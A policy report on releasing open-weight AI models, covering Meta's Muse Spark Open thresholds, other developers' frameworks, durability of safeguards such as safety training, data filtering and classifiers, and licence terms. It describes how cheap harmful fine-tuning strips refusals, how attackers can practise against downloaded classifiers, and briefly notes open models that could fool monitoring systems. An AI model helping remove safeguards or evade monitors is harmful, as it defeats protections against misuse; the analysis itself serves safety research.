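In October, Meta announced that Muse Spark Open met the thresholds for release in its "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", another name for what its report on Muse Spark 1.1 had called the Advanced AI Scaling Framework 14 weeks earlier. Meta acknowledged that open weights raise their own considerations, but it did not state the thresholds or explain how they compared with those of April.

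Meta may also be changing who sets the criteria. In August 2026, eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* reported that the company would give its independent board of directors authority over the safety criteria for future releases, though Meta did not mention the board when it announced Muse Spark Open. Under the April rules, the board oversees compliance in general, while the Chief AI Officer has the final say on individual models. An executive responsible for both building and approving models has a reason to favour release. Independent directors would have less reason to do so, but they would still depend on Meta's staff for the evidence.

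### How Muse Spark Open could have passed

In July, Meta rated Muse Spark 1.1 without safeguards as high-risk for chemical and biological weapons, and possibly for cybersecurity. Meta reduced both risks to "moderate or lower" partly by tracking users' activity over time. It cannot track people who run downloaded copies, so it needed a different argument for publishing the weights of version 1.2 in October.

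Meta stated its conclusion in the announcement but did not explain there how it related to the July ratings. It put the detailed results in the model card. If the April rules still applied, Meta should also have promptly published an updated report, but the full report had apparently not appeared by 5 December.

Under the April framework, the model could have passed in several ways, the most plausible of which concerns cybersecurity. Version 1.1 did well on simple hacking challenges but failed almost all the longer attack scenarios. On ExploitGym, another hard test, it completed only 0.8% of the tasks, compared with 14.8% for GPT-5.5. If version 1.2 also failed the harder tests, even after training for them, Meta could have rated it "moderate or lower" without relying on any safeguards. However, the cyber scores had risen quickly between versions 1.0 and 1.1, which makes this explanation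 less certain.

The chemical and biological rating is much harder to explain. Meta kept the high rating for version 1.1 under two of its three catastrophic outcomes: medium-impact weapons in the hands of people with little or moderate skill, and high-impact weapons in the hands of skilled groups. A newer version of the same model is unlikely to have lost knowledge unless the developer deliberately removed it. Meta may have done so, but the only change it announced was extra safety training. Lambert's estimate that the open version lost just one point of general ability doesn't rule out that Meta removed knowledge, because a model could lose a narrow area of biology without much effect on a general score.

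Meta might instead have relied on refusals. Version 1.1 refused 97.7% of BioTIER requests without outside filters, far above the 80% in the April framework, and the extra training may have made version 1.2 more resistant to jailbreaks. Refusals would protect against people who use the model without modifying it. They would not meet Meta's own requirement to consider attackers who retrain the model, unless retraining were too difficult or expensive. The framework allows Meta to consider costs and access to computing power. A model with 816 billion weights is expensive to retrain, but one well-funded group could do it and share the result.

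Finally, Meta could have argued that Muse Spark Open added little to what attackers already had. Kimi K3, whose weights were already public, did about as well as Muse Spark 1.0 on several biology tests. The April framework is inconsistent about whether this matters. It covers only catastrophic outcomes that people couldn't bring about today without general-purpose AI, and its cyber scenarios compare the cost of an attack with the cost "absent Frontier AI capabilities". Kimi K3 is irrelevant if the comparison is with a world without such AI. Yet in the framework's definition of an uplift study, the control group can use existing AI models. Beginners with Muse Spark Open might do much better than beginners with only the internet, but no better than beginners with Kimi K3. Whether Meta releases the weights could therefore depend on which comparison it uses.

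The most likely explanation, though this is a guess, is that the model failed the harder cyber tests and Meta judged that it added little biological risk because it refused harmful requests and similar open models already existed. The most useful evidence would be chemical and biological test results for a version that Meta had retrained to comply with harmful requests. If that version were still high-risk, the release would be hard to reconcile with the April rules, whatever the refusal rate.

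### Google, OpenAI and developers without public thresholds

Google calls the thresholds in its Frontier Safety Framework "critical capability levels". Each describes an ability, such as giving substantial help to people who want to cause mass casualties, that could lead to severe harm without precautions. Google sets alert thresholds below these levels to give itself time to respond. If a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses it further and plans safeguards for its use and measures to prevent theft of its weights. Google can put deployment on hold if the available measures are not enough.

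The September 2025 version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework sets no separate threshold for open weights, but Google's reasons for preventing theft imply one. Google wants to protect the weights of models that reach a critical capability level partly because a thief could remove the safeguards, and publishing the weights would let anyone do the same.

It is less clear whether the framework governs Gemma in practice. Google wrote it for its most powerful models, and Gemma is deliberately smaller than Gemini. The Gemma 4 model card gives no results for any critical capability level, though Google may have checked the model against all of them. Google may also have reasoned, as Meta did for part of its assessment of Muse Glimmer, that a model weaker than one it had already cleared needed no separate assessment. That reasoning works only if the stronger model passed without its safeguards.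 In 2025, some Gemini models reached Google's alert thresholds for cybersecurity and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so Google can't assume that every model weaker than Gemini is safe to publish.

OpenAI has the clearest example of applying a framework to an open-weight model. Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two levels, "High" for models that could make existing routes to severe harm easier and "Critical" for models that could open new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Before OpenAI deploys a High model, it must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. Its Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation to the company's leadership.

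For gpt-oss, OpenAI applied the High level both to the ordinary model and to the versions it had trained for harm. This was stricter than the framework's procedure for hosted models would have required, because OpenAI treated an attacker's version as the thing it was releasing. It also meant that OpenAI never had to decide what safeguards would be enough for a High model with public weights. Account bans and monitoring would not count for such a model, and refusals would have to survive retraining. OpenAI would have great difficulty justifying its release under the framework as written.

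That limit could keep OpenAI's open models well behind its closed ones, though commercial reasons could explain such a lag equally well.

METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025. Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai were not among them. The count is a year old, and a developer can have internal rules that it doesn't publish. Mistral has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires developers of the most capable models to write a framework and submit it to regulators. DeepSeek and Alibaba signed a set of Chinese industry commitments in December 2024, including some on red-teaming and transparency, but these don't specify a level of risk at which a company must withhold a model.

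Without a public threshold, outsiders can't tell which test results would change a developer's decision to release a model's weights. Mistral let partners and state authorities test Large 4 for dangerous cyber abilities, but before they had finished testing, it promised to release the weights. A published threshold would have shown whether the results could still stop the release.

### A framework written for open weights

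Tse and colleagues wrote their framework for Concordia AI and Z.ai because, they say, nobody had yet set out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models. They borrow the "red lines" and "yellow lines" of an earlier framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Lab. Red lines are unacceptable outcomes, and yellow lines are early warnings that a model is approaching one. They use four dimensions to judge how close an open model can safely come to a red line.

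- **Deployment environment** covers where people run the model, for what purpose and under whose supervision.
- **Threat source** covers who or what could cause harm. The people range from ordinary users with published jailbreaks to groups with resources comparable to a developer's.
- **Enabling capability** is what the model makes possible without its safeguards, including after a well-resourced group has fine-tuned it.
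- **Societal resilience** is how well a society can resist and recover from harm, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

A model crosses the threshold when the first three dimensions together create more risk than society can absorb. Tse and colleagues call for an overall judgement and give no formula. This avoids false precision, but two careful reviewers could look at the same results and disagree about whether to release the model.

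Tse and colleagues argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one. For example, a developer might require stronger safeguards for a hosted model once it completes 60% of the steps in a dangerous procedure, but for an open model once it completes 40%. These numbers are invented, and Tse and colleagues do not say how large the difference should be. They want a lower threshold for open models because a hosted model's filters and monitoring reduce some of the risk, whereas publishing the weights exposes the model to every kind of attacker at once. They would allow the threshold to rise later if people develop better shared defences.

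Resilience is hard to factor into the threshold for a worldwide release. A country that screens DNA orders carefully may be able to tolerate a model that would be dangerous in a country that doesn't, but both receive the same files on the same day. A pathogen made in the second country could also spread to the first. A cautious developer would therefore have to base the threshold on the weakest defences an attacker could exploit, which would make it much stricter than one based on average defences.

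The overall judgement puts a model in one of three zones. A model qualifies for the green zone, where the developer can publish the weights, only if the risk is broadly acceptable even for uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned copies. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict access or release the model in stages. In the red zone, it should suspend the release. Muse Spark 1.1 would not have qualified for green on Meta's own ratings, because Meta considered the risk acceptable only with safeguards that people who downloaded the weights could avoid.

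Tse and colleagues use Z.ai's GLM-5.3 to show that developers can decide how to release a model as well as whether to release it. Citing the danger of misuse, Z.ai first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings. It then widened access and opened its API, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This is better than publishing the weights immediately. But Z.ai helped write the framework, so the example is not independent evidence that the framework works, and Tse and colleagues don't identify a result that would have kept the weights private.

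Under the framework, developers should also repeat the relevant tests after any material change, including a change in the form of release, such as a move from an API to public weights.

Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of the risks they analyse because they found no substantial evidence that releasing weights makes it worse. Meta similarly considers the risk about as likely with any form of deployment, including use only inside the company. This view is reasonable about how often a model starts to act against people's wishes, since the model has the same tendencies wherever it runs. It is less convincing about the consequences, because a developer can shut down a misbehaving hosted model but not copies on other people's computers. Tse and colleagues also warn that flaws in an open model, including an ability to fool monitoring systems, can spread to the many products built on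 it. Their exclusion of loss of control is only partial, since the red lines they borrow already include it and they promise to add it to their analysis if evidence emerges.

### When every release adds only a little

Marginal risk is attractive as a release rule because it measures the difference the developer's decision would make. Tse and colleagues use it to decide how much scrutiny a model needs. Open models that exceed the best closed ones should get the most intensive tests and an outside audit, while models well below them need only lighter checks. This saves effort, but as the best closed models improve, a model could qualify for lighter checks while being more dangerous than anything that existed two years earlier.

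A series of small steps causes a similar problem. In a hypothetical example, 1% of attempts at one kind of attack succeed when no open model can help. Six developers then release models one after another, and each model raises the success rate by a fifth compared with the best model already available. All six developers follow the same rule, which allows releases that raise the rate by less than a quarter.

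| Release | Success rate before | Success rate after | Rise from this release | Total rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00% | 1.20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 1.20% | 1.44% | 20% | 44% |
| 3 | 1.44% | 1.73% | 20% | 73% |
| 4 | 1.73% | 2.07% | 20% | 107% |
| 5 | 2.07% | 2.49% | 20% | 149% |
| 6 | 2.49% | 2.99% | 20% | 199% |

Every model passes, but the success rate roughly triples (1.2^6 ≈ 2.99), so about 30 of every 1,000 attempts by attackers would succeed instead of 10. No developer could have seen the problem by looking only at its own model.

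The rule does prevent large jumps. If the third and fourth developers had kept their models private, the fifth would have raised the rate by 73%, from 1.44% to 2.49%, and would have had to withhold its model. So each release makes the next one easier to approve. A developer whose model fails the rule could also wait for a rival to publish a slightly weaker one, or first publish a weaker version itself.

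Defenders of the marginal risk standard reply that a developer controls only its own release. If people can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one prevents no attacks and deprives legitimate users of its benefits. This argument is strong when the models are equivalent, but it doesn't cover the releases in the table, which all add something to what was already available.

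They can also point to improving defences. Open models help people find and fix software flaws, and societies can adapt in other ways. If better defences halved the success rate of every attack during the series, the final figure would be about 1.5% instead of 3%, still 50% higher than at the start. To cancel out the six releases, defences would have to prevent about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. They might do so in cybersecurity, where a company can install a software fix within hours. That is less plausible in biology, where defences such as vaccines take much longer.

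Another reply is that an absolute limit would restrain only the developers careful enough to adopt one. OpenAI allows for this in its Preparedness Framework, which lets it relax its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must say so publicly, find that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions make the exception more defensible, but it still lets the least cautious developer influence everyone else's standard.

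Developers could keep the comparison with existing models and add a limit on how much risk may rise from a fixed date. In the invented series, a rule that the success rate must not exceed twice its starting level would block the fourth release. Tse and colleagues move in this direction by asking developers to review regularly whether the accumulated change calls for a different threshold. But the fourth developer could fairly object that its model raised the rate by the same proportion as each of the three before it. It would also have little reason to withhold its model if the fifth and sixth developers had not accepted the same limit, so a limit on total risk would probably have to bind all of them.

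## Safeguards shipped with the weights

Only some safeguards can help a developer meet a risk threshold for an open-weight release. Safeguards trained into the weights are copied along with the files, but filters and monitoring run as separate software, so they protect people only if whoever runs the model installs them and leaves them on.

### Safety training

Most of the developers compared here train their models to refuse harmful requests. After a model has learned to predict text, the developer fine-tunes it on example conversations. Some of these conversations pair a harmful request with a refusal, and others pair a harmless request that sounds dangerous with a useful answer. Many developers then add reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a person or another model scores highly.

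Safety training changes what a model tends to do much more than what it knows, so when FAR.AI removed the safeguards from Llama 3 models, their knowledge scores barely changed.

The effects of safety training are part of the downloaded weights, but they rarely last if someone deliberately trains the model to remove them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the research and found that attackers had consistently undone the best safety training within dozens of steps of harmful fine-tuning. Each step adjusts the weights once, after the model processes a small batch of examples.

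Customers can also damage the safeguards by accident when they fine-tune a model. In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model on Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers with no harmful purpose. The share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose from 0.3% to 16.1%.

Accidental damage to safeguards matters for Muse Spark Open because Meta encourages developers to customise it. Meta says the results of the model's extra safety training show strong safeguards in every risk category it measured. In the announcement, Meta did not describe the method or say how much training it had added, and it reported no test of whether refusals survive a typical customisation. Such a test would be fairly inexpensive and would not require Meta to imagine an attacker.

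Lambert estimates that the extra training lowered the model's score on a general index of ability by only one point, but the index might not reflect a narrower loss. If the model now refuses legitimate questions about viruses or software flaws, biologists and security researchers would notice even if the score barely changed.

### Filtering the training data

A developer can also try to keep a model from learning dangerous material by using software to score each document in the training data and removing those that seem too hazardous before training begins. Tse and colleagues consider this one of the most durable defences for open weights, because fine-tuning can easily restore a hidden ability but has to teach a missing one from scratch.

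The best evidence for this comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, who tried to keep a model from learning about biological threats by filtering its training data. They flagged documents using a list of telltale terms, then used a classifier to decide which of those to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data, using about 550 billion tokens for each.

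The filtered models knew much less about biological threats and did about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated tests. To simulate an attack, the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on text about biological threats for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The models still resisted this training substantially, and for more than ten times as long as models whose safeguards were added after the main training.

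These results are encouraging, but an attack of that size is cheap. The 300 million tokens are about 0.05% of the original training text, and Casper and colleagues note that an attack lasting thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding enough good text on the subject might be a bigger obstacle than paying for the computing, but nobody has established how big. The models in this experiment also had less than a hundredth as many weights as Muse Spark Open. Larger models learn more from each example, and it is unclear whether they would need much stricter filtering.

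Filtering also can't stop a user from supplying the missing information. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model a relevant passage along with the question, it could use the passage to answer. Many people now run models with web search, which can find such passages automatically. A model that knows little biology may be worse at choosing what to search for and judging what it finds, as human beginners are. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models, although the value of filtering depends heavily on the result.

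Two other experiments from 2025 give weaker support. Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's training data. The model's score on multiple-choice questions about those subjects fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. The researchers found no significant loss on ordinary tests. They measured what the model knew, but not how quickly an attacker could teach it what it didn't know.

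In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues tried to change a model's behaviour by filtering harmful web text, rewriting some of it as safer educational material and adding refusal examples to the main training data. The success rate of attacks on their model fell from 38.8% to 8.4%. Tse and colleagues cite all three experiments as evidence that filtered models resist harmful fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues, however, conclude that filtering can leave a lasting gap in the model's knowledge when it removes an entire field of science or engineering, but is not a durable safeguard when it targets habits such as toxicity or refusal, or only a niche scientific topic.

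The narrower conclusion is more convincing because changing a habit takes far less training than learning a field of knowledge. Some people worked on both *Deep Ignorance* and the review, so it would be useful for another team to repeat the experiment.

Of the developers compared here, OpenAI has given the clearest account of filtering an open-weight model's training data. It reused its GPT-4o filters to remove hazardous biology text from the data for gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues describe the filtering as ineffective, citing the worst-case study, in which gpt-oss did about as well on biology as the less filtered o4-mini. OpenAI may have removed too little, or gpt-oss may have learned the same things from other texts. Outsiders can't tell which, because model cards often omit how much data developers filtered.

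In its April account of how it builds and tests its Muse models, Meta also says that it filters their training data. Muse Spark 1.0 still did well on the WMDP biology and chemistry questions, whereas the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* scored close to chance on the more demanding version of the biology test. Meta evidently did not try to remove the whole field from Muse Spark's training data, and customers in medicine and research would probably have objected if it had.

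Safety and usefulness conflict more sharply in cybersecurity. A defender looking for a flaw in a program needs nearly the same knowledge as an attacker, so it may be impossible to filter out what helps attackers without also losing what helps defenders. Filtering too broadly also removes good data, and O'Brien and colleagues removed many harmless documents along with the hazardous ones. A developer may discover such a mistake only after a long and costly training run, and correcting it can mean starting again.

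More recent work tries to avoid this choice. Tse and colleagues describe attempts to confine selected abilities to separate modules during the main training, so that the developer can leave those modules out of the public release. The developer could still offer the complete model to vetted biologists. Researchers have demonstrated the method only at small scale.

### Training a model to resist tampering

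Other researchers accept that a model will learn some dangerous material and try to make that material hard to recover. In one approach, they repeatedly simulate an attacker fine-tuning the model during training and adjust the weights to make the attack less effective. Another approach disrupts the model's internal representation of harmful subjects. The aim is to make removing the safeguards cost almost as much as training a new model.

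Current methods fall far short of that. The figures below come from the review by Casper and colleagues and from *Deep Ignorance*.

| Safeguard in the weights | Harmful fine-tuning it resisted | Who ran the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training and unlearning | At most dozens of steps | Many research teams |
| Best tamper-resistant training | Several hundred steps | Researchers other than its inventors |
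| Filtered training data | Up to 10,000 steps | The researchers who built the filter |

Unlearning means training a finished model to forget a subject. It often hides the knowledge without erasing it, which would explain why, in the research cited earlier, fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples could bring the knowledge back.

Researchers who design tamper-resistant methods often report that their models withstood thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. A step usually covers several examples, so the difference between these figures and several hundred steps is smaller than it looks. The researchers also tend to test against the attacks they had in mind when designing the defence, and a method that holds against those can fail against others. Tse and colleagues warn that the usual tests can make safeguards seem more durable than they are. The result for filtered data deserves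 the same caution until outsiders have tried harder to break the safeguard.

The safeguards that survive several rounds of fine-tuning tend to leave the model with less general knowledge and less fluent writing. Few developers would accept that in a model meant to compete on benchmarks. Tamper resistance could also hinder legitimate customers, since a company adapting a model to its own work uses the same fine-tuning tools as an attacker.

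Some researchers have proposed teaching a model false information about hazardous procedures, so that an attacker who gets past its refusals receives instructions that don't work. So far, it has been hard to get models to give the false information consistently when questions are worded differently, and the errors can spread to related facts the developer wanted to keep accurate.

A developer might instead publish encrypted weights or tie a model to approved hardware. Users would then need permission from the developer or a hardware maker to run it, so the model would no longer be open-weight in the usual sense. The technology is also not ready. Casper and colleagues report that current systems for computing on encrypted data can handle models with tens of millions of weights. The large open models of autumn 2026 have hundreds of billions or more.

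### Companion classifiers

A companion classifier checks a conversation from outside the main model. The person running the model sends each user message to the classifier first. If the message passes the check, the main model writes a reply, which the classifier can also check before the user sees it. The person running the model decides how to respond when the classifier flags something, such as by blocking the reply, asking a human to look at it or just keeping a record.

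| Classifier | Developer | What it takes in | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (2025) | Meta | A conversation, with text or images | "Safe" or "unsafe", with codes for the types of harm |
| ShieldGemma (2024) | Google | Text and a written safety rule | "Yes" or "no" on whether the text breaks the rule, with a probability |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (2025) | OpenAI | Text and a policy written by the deployer | A verdict and the reasoning behind it |
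| Qwen3Guard (2025) | Alibaba | A user's request or a model's reply | "Safe", "controversial" or "unsafe" |
| Shieldstral (2026) | Mistral | Text or images and rules in plain language | Whether the content breaks the rules |

Llama Guard 4 comes with 14 categories of harm, including violent crime, sexual content and weapons capable of mass casualties. A school or a hospital may need different rules. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the deployer writes a policy and can change it without retraining the classifier. The classifier is slower because it reasons through the policy for each piece of content. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can be more accurate on a complicated risk, and suggests using a small, fast classifier to select the content that gpt-oss-safeguard should check.

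Mistral's Shieldstral also applies rules written in plain language. Mistral says this small model matches classifiers seven times its size, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Small size is useful because a classifier has to run on every message and sometimes every reply.

When harmful messages are rare, even an accurate classifier can flag mostly innocent users. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 messages are harmful, and a classifier catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It will flag 90 harmful messages and 999 harmless ones, so about 92% of its warnings will be false. The deployer can make it less sensitive, but it will then miss more of the harmful messages. A small company that receives hundreds of complaints and almost never sees a real attack may turn the classifier off.

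Companion classifiers work best for deployers who want to prevent harm but have little expertise. A company building a homework helper on an open model can download a classifier and block most sexual content or instructions for violence without training anything. Classifiers also help companies that host open models for others. If a host screens every request, its customers can't switch the classifier off, and the host gains much of the control that the original developer gave up.

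None of this stops someone who runs the model privately, because the classifier is a separate program and they can run the main model without it. An attacker can also download the classifier and practise on it privately, which helps against any host that uses the same version unchanged. Tse and colleagues still recommend classifiers because they prevent accidents and deter unskilled users.

DeepSeek has published part of the safeguard it runs outside the model. Its hosted service checks conversations against a list of keywords and sends suspicious ones to another model for review. The *Nature* paper on R1 includes the instructions for that review, so others could build something similar.

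### Which safeguards developers report

Casper and colleagues also examined what developers say about safeguards designed for open weights. Among organisations that had released a general-purpose model in 2025, they chose the ten with the most downloads on Hugging Face as of October that year. They read the technical report or model card for each organisation's most downloaded model, looking for five practices: curating training data for safety, training the model to resist tampering, testing tampered versions, staged release and provenance. Provenance covers ways to identify a model or trace which model an altered copy came from, such as a watermark in the weights.

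| Model | Developer | Safety-related data curation | Tests of tampered versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | A paragraph | A separate paper |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | One to three sentences | No mention |
| Gemma 3 | Google | One to three sentences | No mention |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | No mention | No mention |
| GLM-4.5 | Z.ai | No mention | No mention |
| Granite 3.3 | IBM | A full section | No mention |
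| Nemotron Nano | Nvidia | A paragraph | No mention |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | A paragraph | No mention |
| EXAONE Deep | LG | No mention | No mention |
| LLaDA 8B | GSAI-ML | No mention | No mention |

None of the ten mentioned staged release, provenance or training against tampering. Six mentioned data curation, but some of those passages describe safety fine-tuning later in training, which is much easier to undo than filtering data before the main training run.

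The researchers also looked at six image and video models, most of them common tools for making deepfakes. Only two of the developers mentioned curating data for safety. The omission is serious because altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

The survey measures disclosure, and a developer may do more than it reports. For example, DeepSeek hosted a preview before releasing R1, a limited form of staging that it did not mention in the R1 report. The survey also leaves out companion classifiers because users can easily disable them, although Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia had each released one. It includes no language models from Meta, Mistral or Moonshot, and it predates all 2026 releases.

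Even so, the pattern fits developers' incentives. Casper and colleagues point out that companies have little reason to develop strong safeguards for open weights. A developer that filters its data carefully pays for the work, and its model may lose some useful knowledge. Its customers mostly see benchmark scores and refusal rates, which reflect little of that effort.

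## Licences and acceptable-use terms

A licence sets the conditions on which other people may copy and use a developer's model. Its terms can depend on facts the model can't check, such as who is using it and why. For example, a bank and a thief may type the same request to look for flaws in the bank's software. A safeguard has to treat the two requests alike, but a licence can permit the bank's use and forbid the thief's. A licence can also set different terms for large companies or for users in certain countries, and it gives the developer grounds to sue someone who breaks its terms.

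A licence cannot technically prevent a forbidden use, so it matters only if the user cares about breaking it, or if the developer later finds out and can identify who did it. A refusal trained into the model works before the harm happens, and it applies to anyone who runs the unmodified model, including people the developer will never hear of.

Many licences come with an acceptable-use policy, a list of forbidden uses. Meta made the policy for Llama 3 part of the licence, so anyone who breaks the policy also breaks the licence. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes the clause in *Llama Community License Agreement*.

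### Permissive and custom licences

The simplest choice for a developer is a standard permissive software licence, usually MIT or Apache 2.0. Under either one, anyone can run the model, change it, sell access to it and keep the changes secret. Users who pass on copies must include the copyright notice and the licence. Apache 2.0 also requires them to mark files they have changed. It gives users a licence to relevant patents, which ends if they sue claiming that the software infringes their own patents. Both licences disclaim warranties and liability, and neither restricts what people use the model for.

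Custom licences usually restrict who may use a model or for what purpose, so they tend to fail the standard definition of open-source software. Mozilla lists the definition's ten points, which include no discrimination against persons or groups, or against fields of endeavour. A clause that excludes very large companies breaks the rule about groups, and a ban on military use breaks the rule about fields.

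A permissive licence doesn't make a model fully open source. In *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*, Saini (2026) quotes Amanda Brock, head of the industry body OpenUK, as saying that Meta released Muse Glimmer on "a true open source licence without any commercial restrictions", but without the training data and code. The licence can also affect a developer's duties under EU law, although Constantin notes that the open-source exemption does not cover frontier models.

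Not every custom licence restricts use. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) lists models released without a use policy. Most had Apache or MIT licences, but they also include Alibaba's Qwen-VL, which had a custom licence, and Meta's music generator MusicGen, which had a noncommercial one. The model card for one of the listed models warned against using it with the public without further guardrails and users' consent, but ignoring a warning like this does not breach a contract.

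### Meta's terms, from Llama to Muse

Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023) required a company to get separate permission from Meta if its products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the model's release. Only a few companies were that large, and most of them were Meta's rivals. A company that passed the limit after the release could keep using that version without separate permission.

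The Llama 3 licence, as ConductAtlas summarises it, also barred people from using Llama's outputs to improve a competing language model. Meta relaxed this in July 2024 with Llama 3.1. Under Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License*, a company can train another model on Llama's outputs, but if it distributes that model, the name must begin with "Llama". According to a clause that ConductAtlas quotes, Meta does not count the outputs themselves as derivative works, so the naming rule is a condition the user accepts, not a claim to own the text.

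Products built on Llama must display a notice such as "Built with Llama". The use policy bans uses including violence, weapons development and military applications.

The use policy for Llama 4 also has a regional limit. Meta grants no rights in its multimodal models, which take images as well as text, to individuals living in the European Union or companies based there. Every Llama 4 model is multimodal, so the limit covers the whole family. End users of a finished product are exempt, so a French start-up can't build an app on Llama 4, but its staff can use an American company's app that runs on it. Meta announced in July 2024 that it would keep its multimodal models out of the EU because it found the regulatory environment there unpredictable.

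Meta prohibits commercial use of some research models. Its *Code World Model License* (2025), which covers a programming model, permits only noncommercial research and includes a use policy.

In 2026 Meta used two very different licences for its open Muse models. It released the small Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, according to Hugging Face, and the far larger Muse Spark Open under a new Muse Model License. Meta says the new licence has "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free.

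Published accounts of those terms disagree about who has to pay. Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, reports that a company needs a separate agreement if it sells hosted access to the model and its gross revenue over 12 months exceeds $20 million. Lambert says the limit is $20 million a month across the entire business and applies to companies that deploy the model, whether or not they sell hosted access.

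| Hypothetical company | Separate agreement, by Riley's account | Separate agreement, by Lambert's account |
|---|---|---|
| Sells hosted access; revenue of $5 million a month | Yes | No |
| Builds the model into its own software; revenue of $30 million a month | No | Yes |
| Sells hosted access; revenue of $30 million a month | Yes | Yes |
| Uses the model only for internal research | No | No |

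Riley's account is more specific about the period and the activity. Lambert's figure matches a monthly limit that other developers had already used, so Meta may have copied that limit, or Lambert may have been thinking of those licences. A company near either limit should rely on the licence text rather than a summary.

The other terms are less disputed. Riley and *Muse Spark Open* (Digital Matters, 2026) both report that products must carry the label "Built with Muse Spark Open", which Lambert shortens to "Built with Muse". Riley adds that the terms prohibit military and critical-infrastructure uses. According to Digital Matters, Meta also says the model is not intended for anyone under 18, which would be a problem for a company making a homework helper.

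Lambert also reports that the conditions cover the model's outputs and models derived from it. He thinks this makes it unclear whether a company can safely use Muse Spark Open to generate training data. The Llama 3.2 rule was easier to follow, because a company that trained on the outputs knew it had to change the name.

### How other developers license their models

| Model | Licence | Limit on company size or revenue | Restrictions on use |
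|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemma 1 to 3 (2024–25) | Custom | None | Use policy |
| Google, Gemma 4 (2026) | Apache 2.0 | None | None |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 2 (2024) | Custom research licence | Any commercial use needs a separate licence | Research and other noncommercial use |
| Mistral, Devstral 2 (2025) | Modified MIT | No rights above $20 million in monthly revenue | None |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 (2025) | Apache 2.0 | None | None |
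| OpenAI, gpt-oss (2025) | Apache 2.0 with a usage policy | None | Obey the law |
| DeepSeek, V3 (December 2024) | Custom | None | List of banned uses, including military |
| DeepSeek, R1 (2025) | MIT | None | None |
| Alibaba, Qwen2.5-72B (2024) | Custom | Separate licence above 100 million monthly users | Export rules |
| Alibaba, Qwen3 (2025) | Apache 2.0 | None | None |
| Moonshot AI, Kimi K2 (2025) | Modified MIT | Large companies must display the model's name | None |
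| Z.ai, GLM-4.5 (2025) | MIT | None | None |

Google's original Gemma terms required anyone who passed on the model or an altered version to bind the next user to the same list of banned uses. A model trained on Gemma's outputs to perform like Gemma counted as an altered version. Google also reserved the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise" if it believed someone had broken the terms, though it has no practical way to do this to a copy on someone else's computer. Google dropped all these conditions with Gemma 4.

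Mistral has alternated between permissive and restrictive licences. It released its first models under Apache 2.0, then in 2024 began publishing the weights of some stronger models for research only and selling commercial licences separately. It returned to Apache 2.0 for Mistral Large 3. Devstral 2, a programming model released the same month, has a modified MIT licence that denies all rights to companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue. The smaller version, Devstral Small 2, has an ordinary Apache licence.

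In its usage policy for gpt-oss, which is only a few lines long, OpenAI asks users to comply with applicable law. Since the law applies to them anyway, the policy adds very little.

Moonshot AI modified the MIT licence for Kimi K2 to require any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to prominently display "Kimi K2" in its interface. Lambert writes that prominent open-model developers now also use revenue limits to get a share of what other companies earn by reselling access, citing Kimi as an example.

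### What the clauses are for

Lists of banned uses are the clauses most clearly aimed at preventing harm. They also help a developer show, after something goes wrong, that it never authorised the use. Developers can change these lists to suit particular users. For example, in November 2024 Meta announced that it would let US defence and intelligence agencies and their contractors use Llama, despite the ban on military applications. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* has an entry for researchers and government agencies who aren't sure whether the licence or policy permits their plans.

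Limits on company size and revenue protect the developer's income but do not affect safety by themselves. They allow a small criminal group to use the free licence and may exclude a large hospital network. Bans on training rival models have the same commercial purpose. Naming rules mostly provide publicity, although they could also help the public trace a faulty product back to its base model.

Disclaimers of liability limit the developer's legal exposure, as does Meta's exclusion of EU companies from the Llama 4 licence. The exclusion is hard to explain as a safety measure, because someone in the EU is no more likely to misuse the model than someone in the US.

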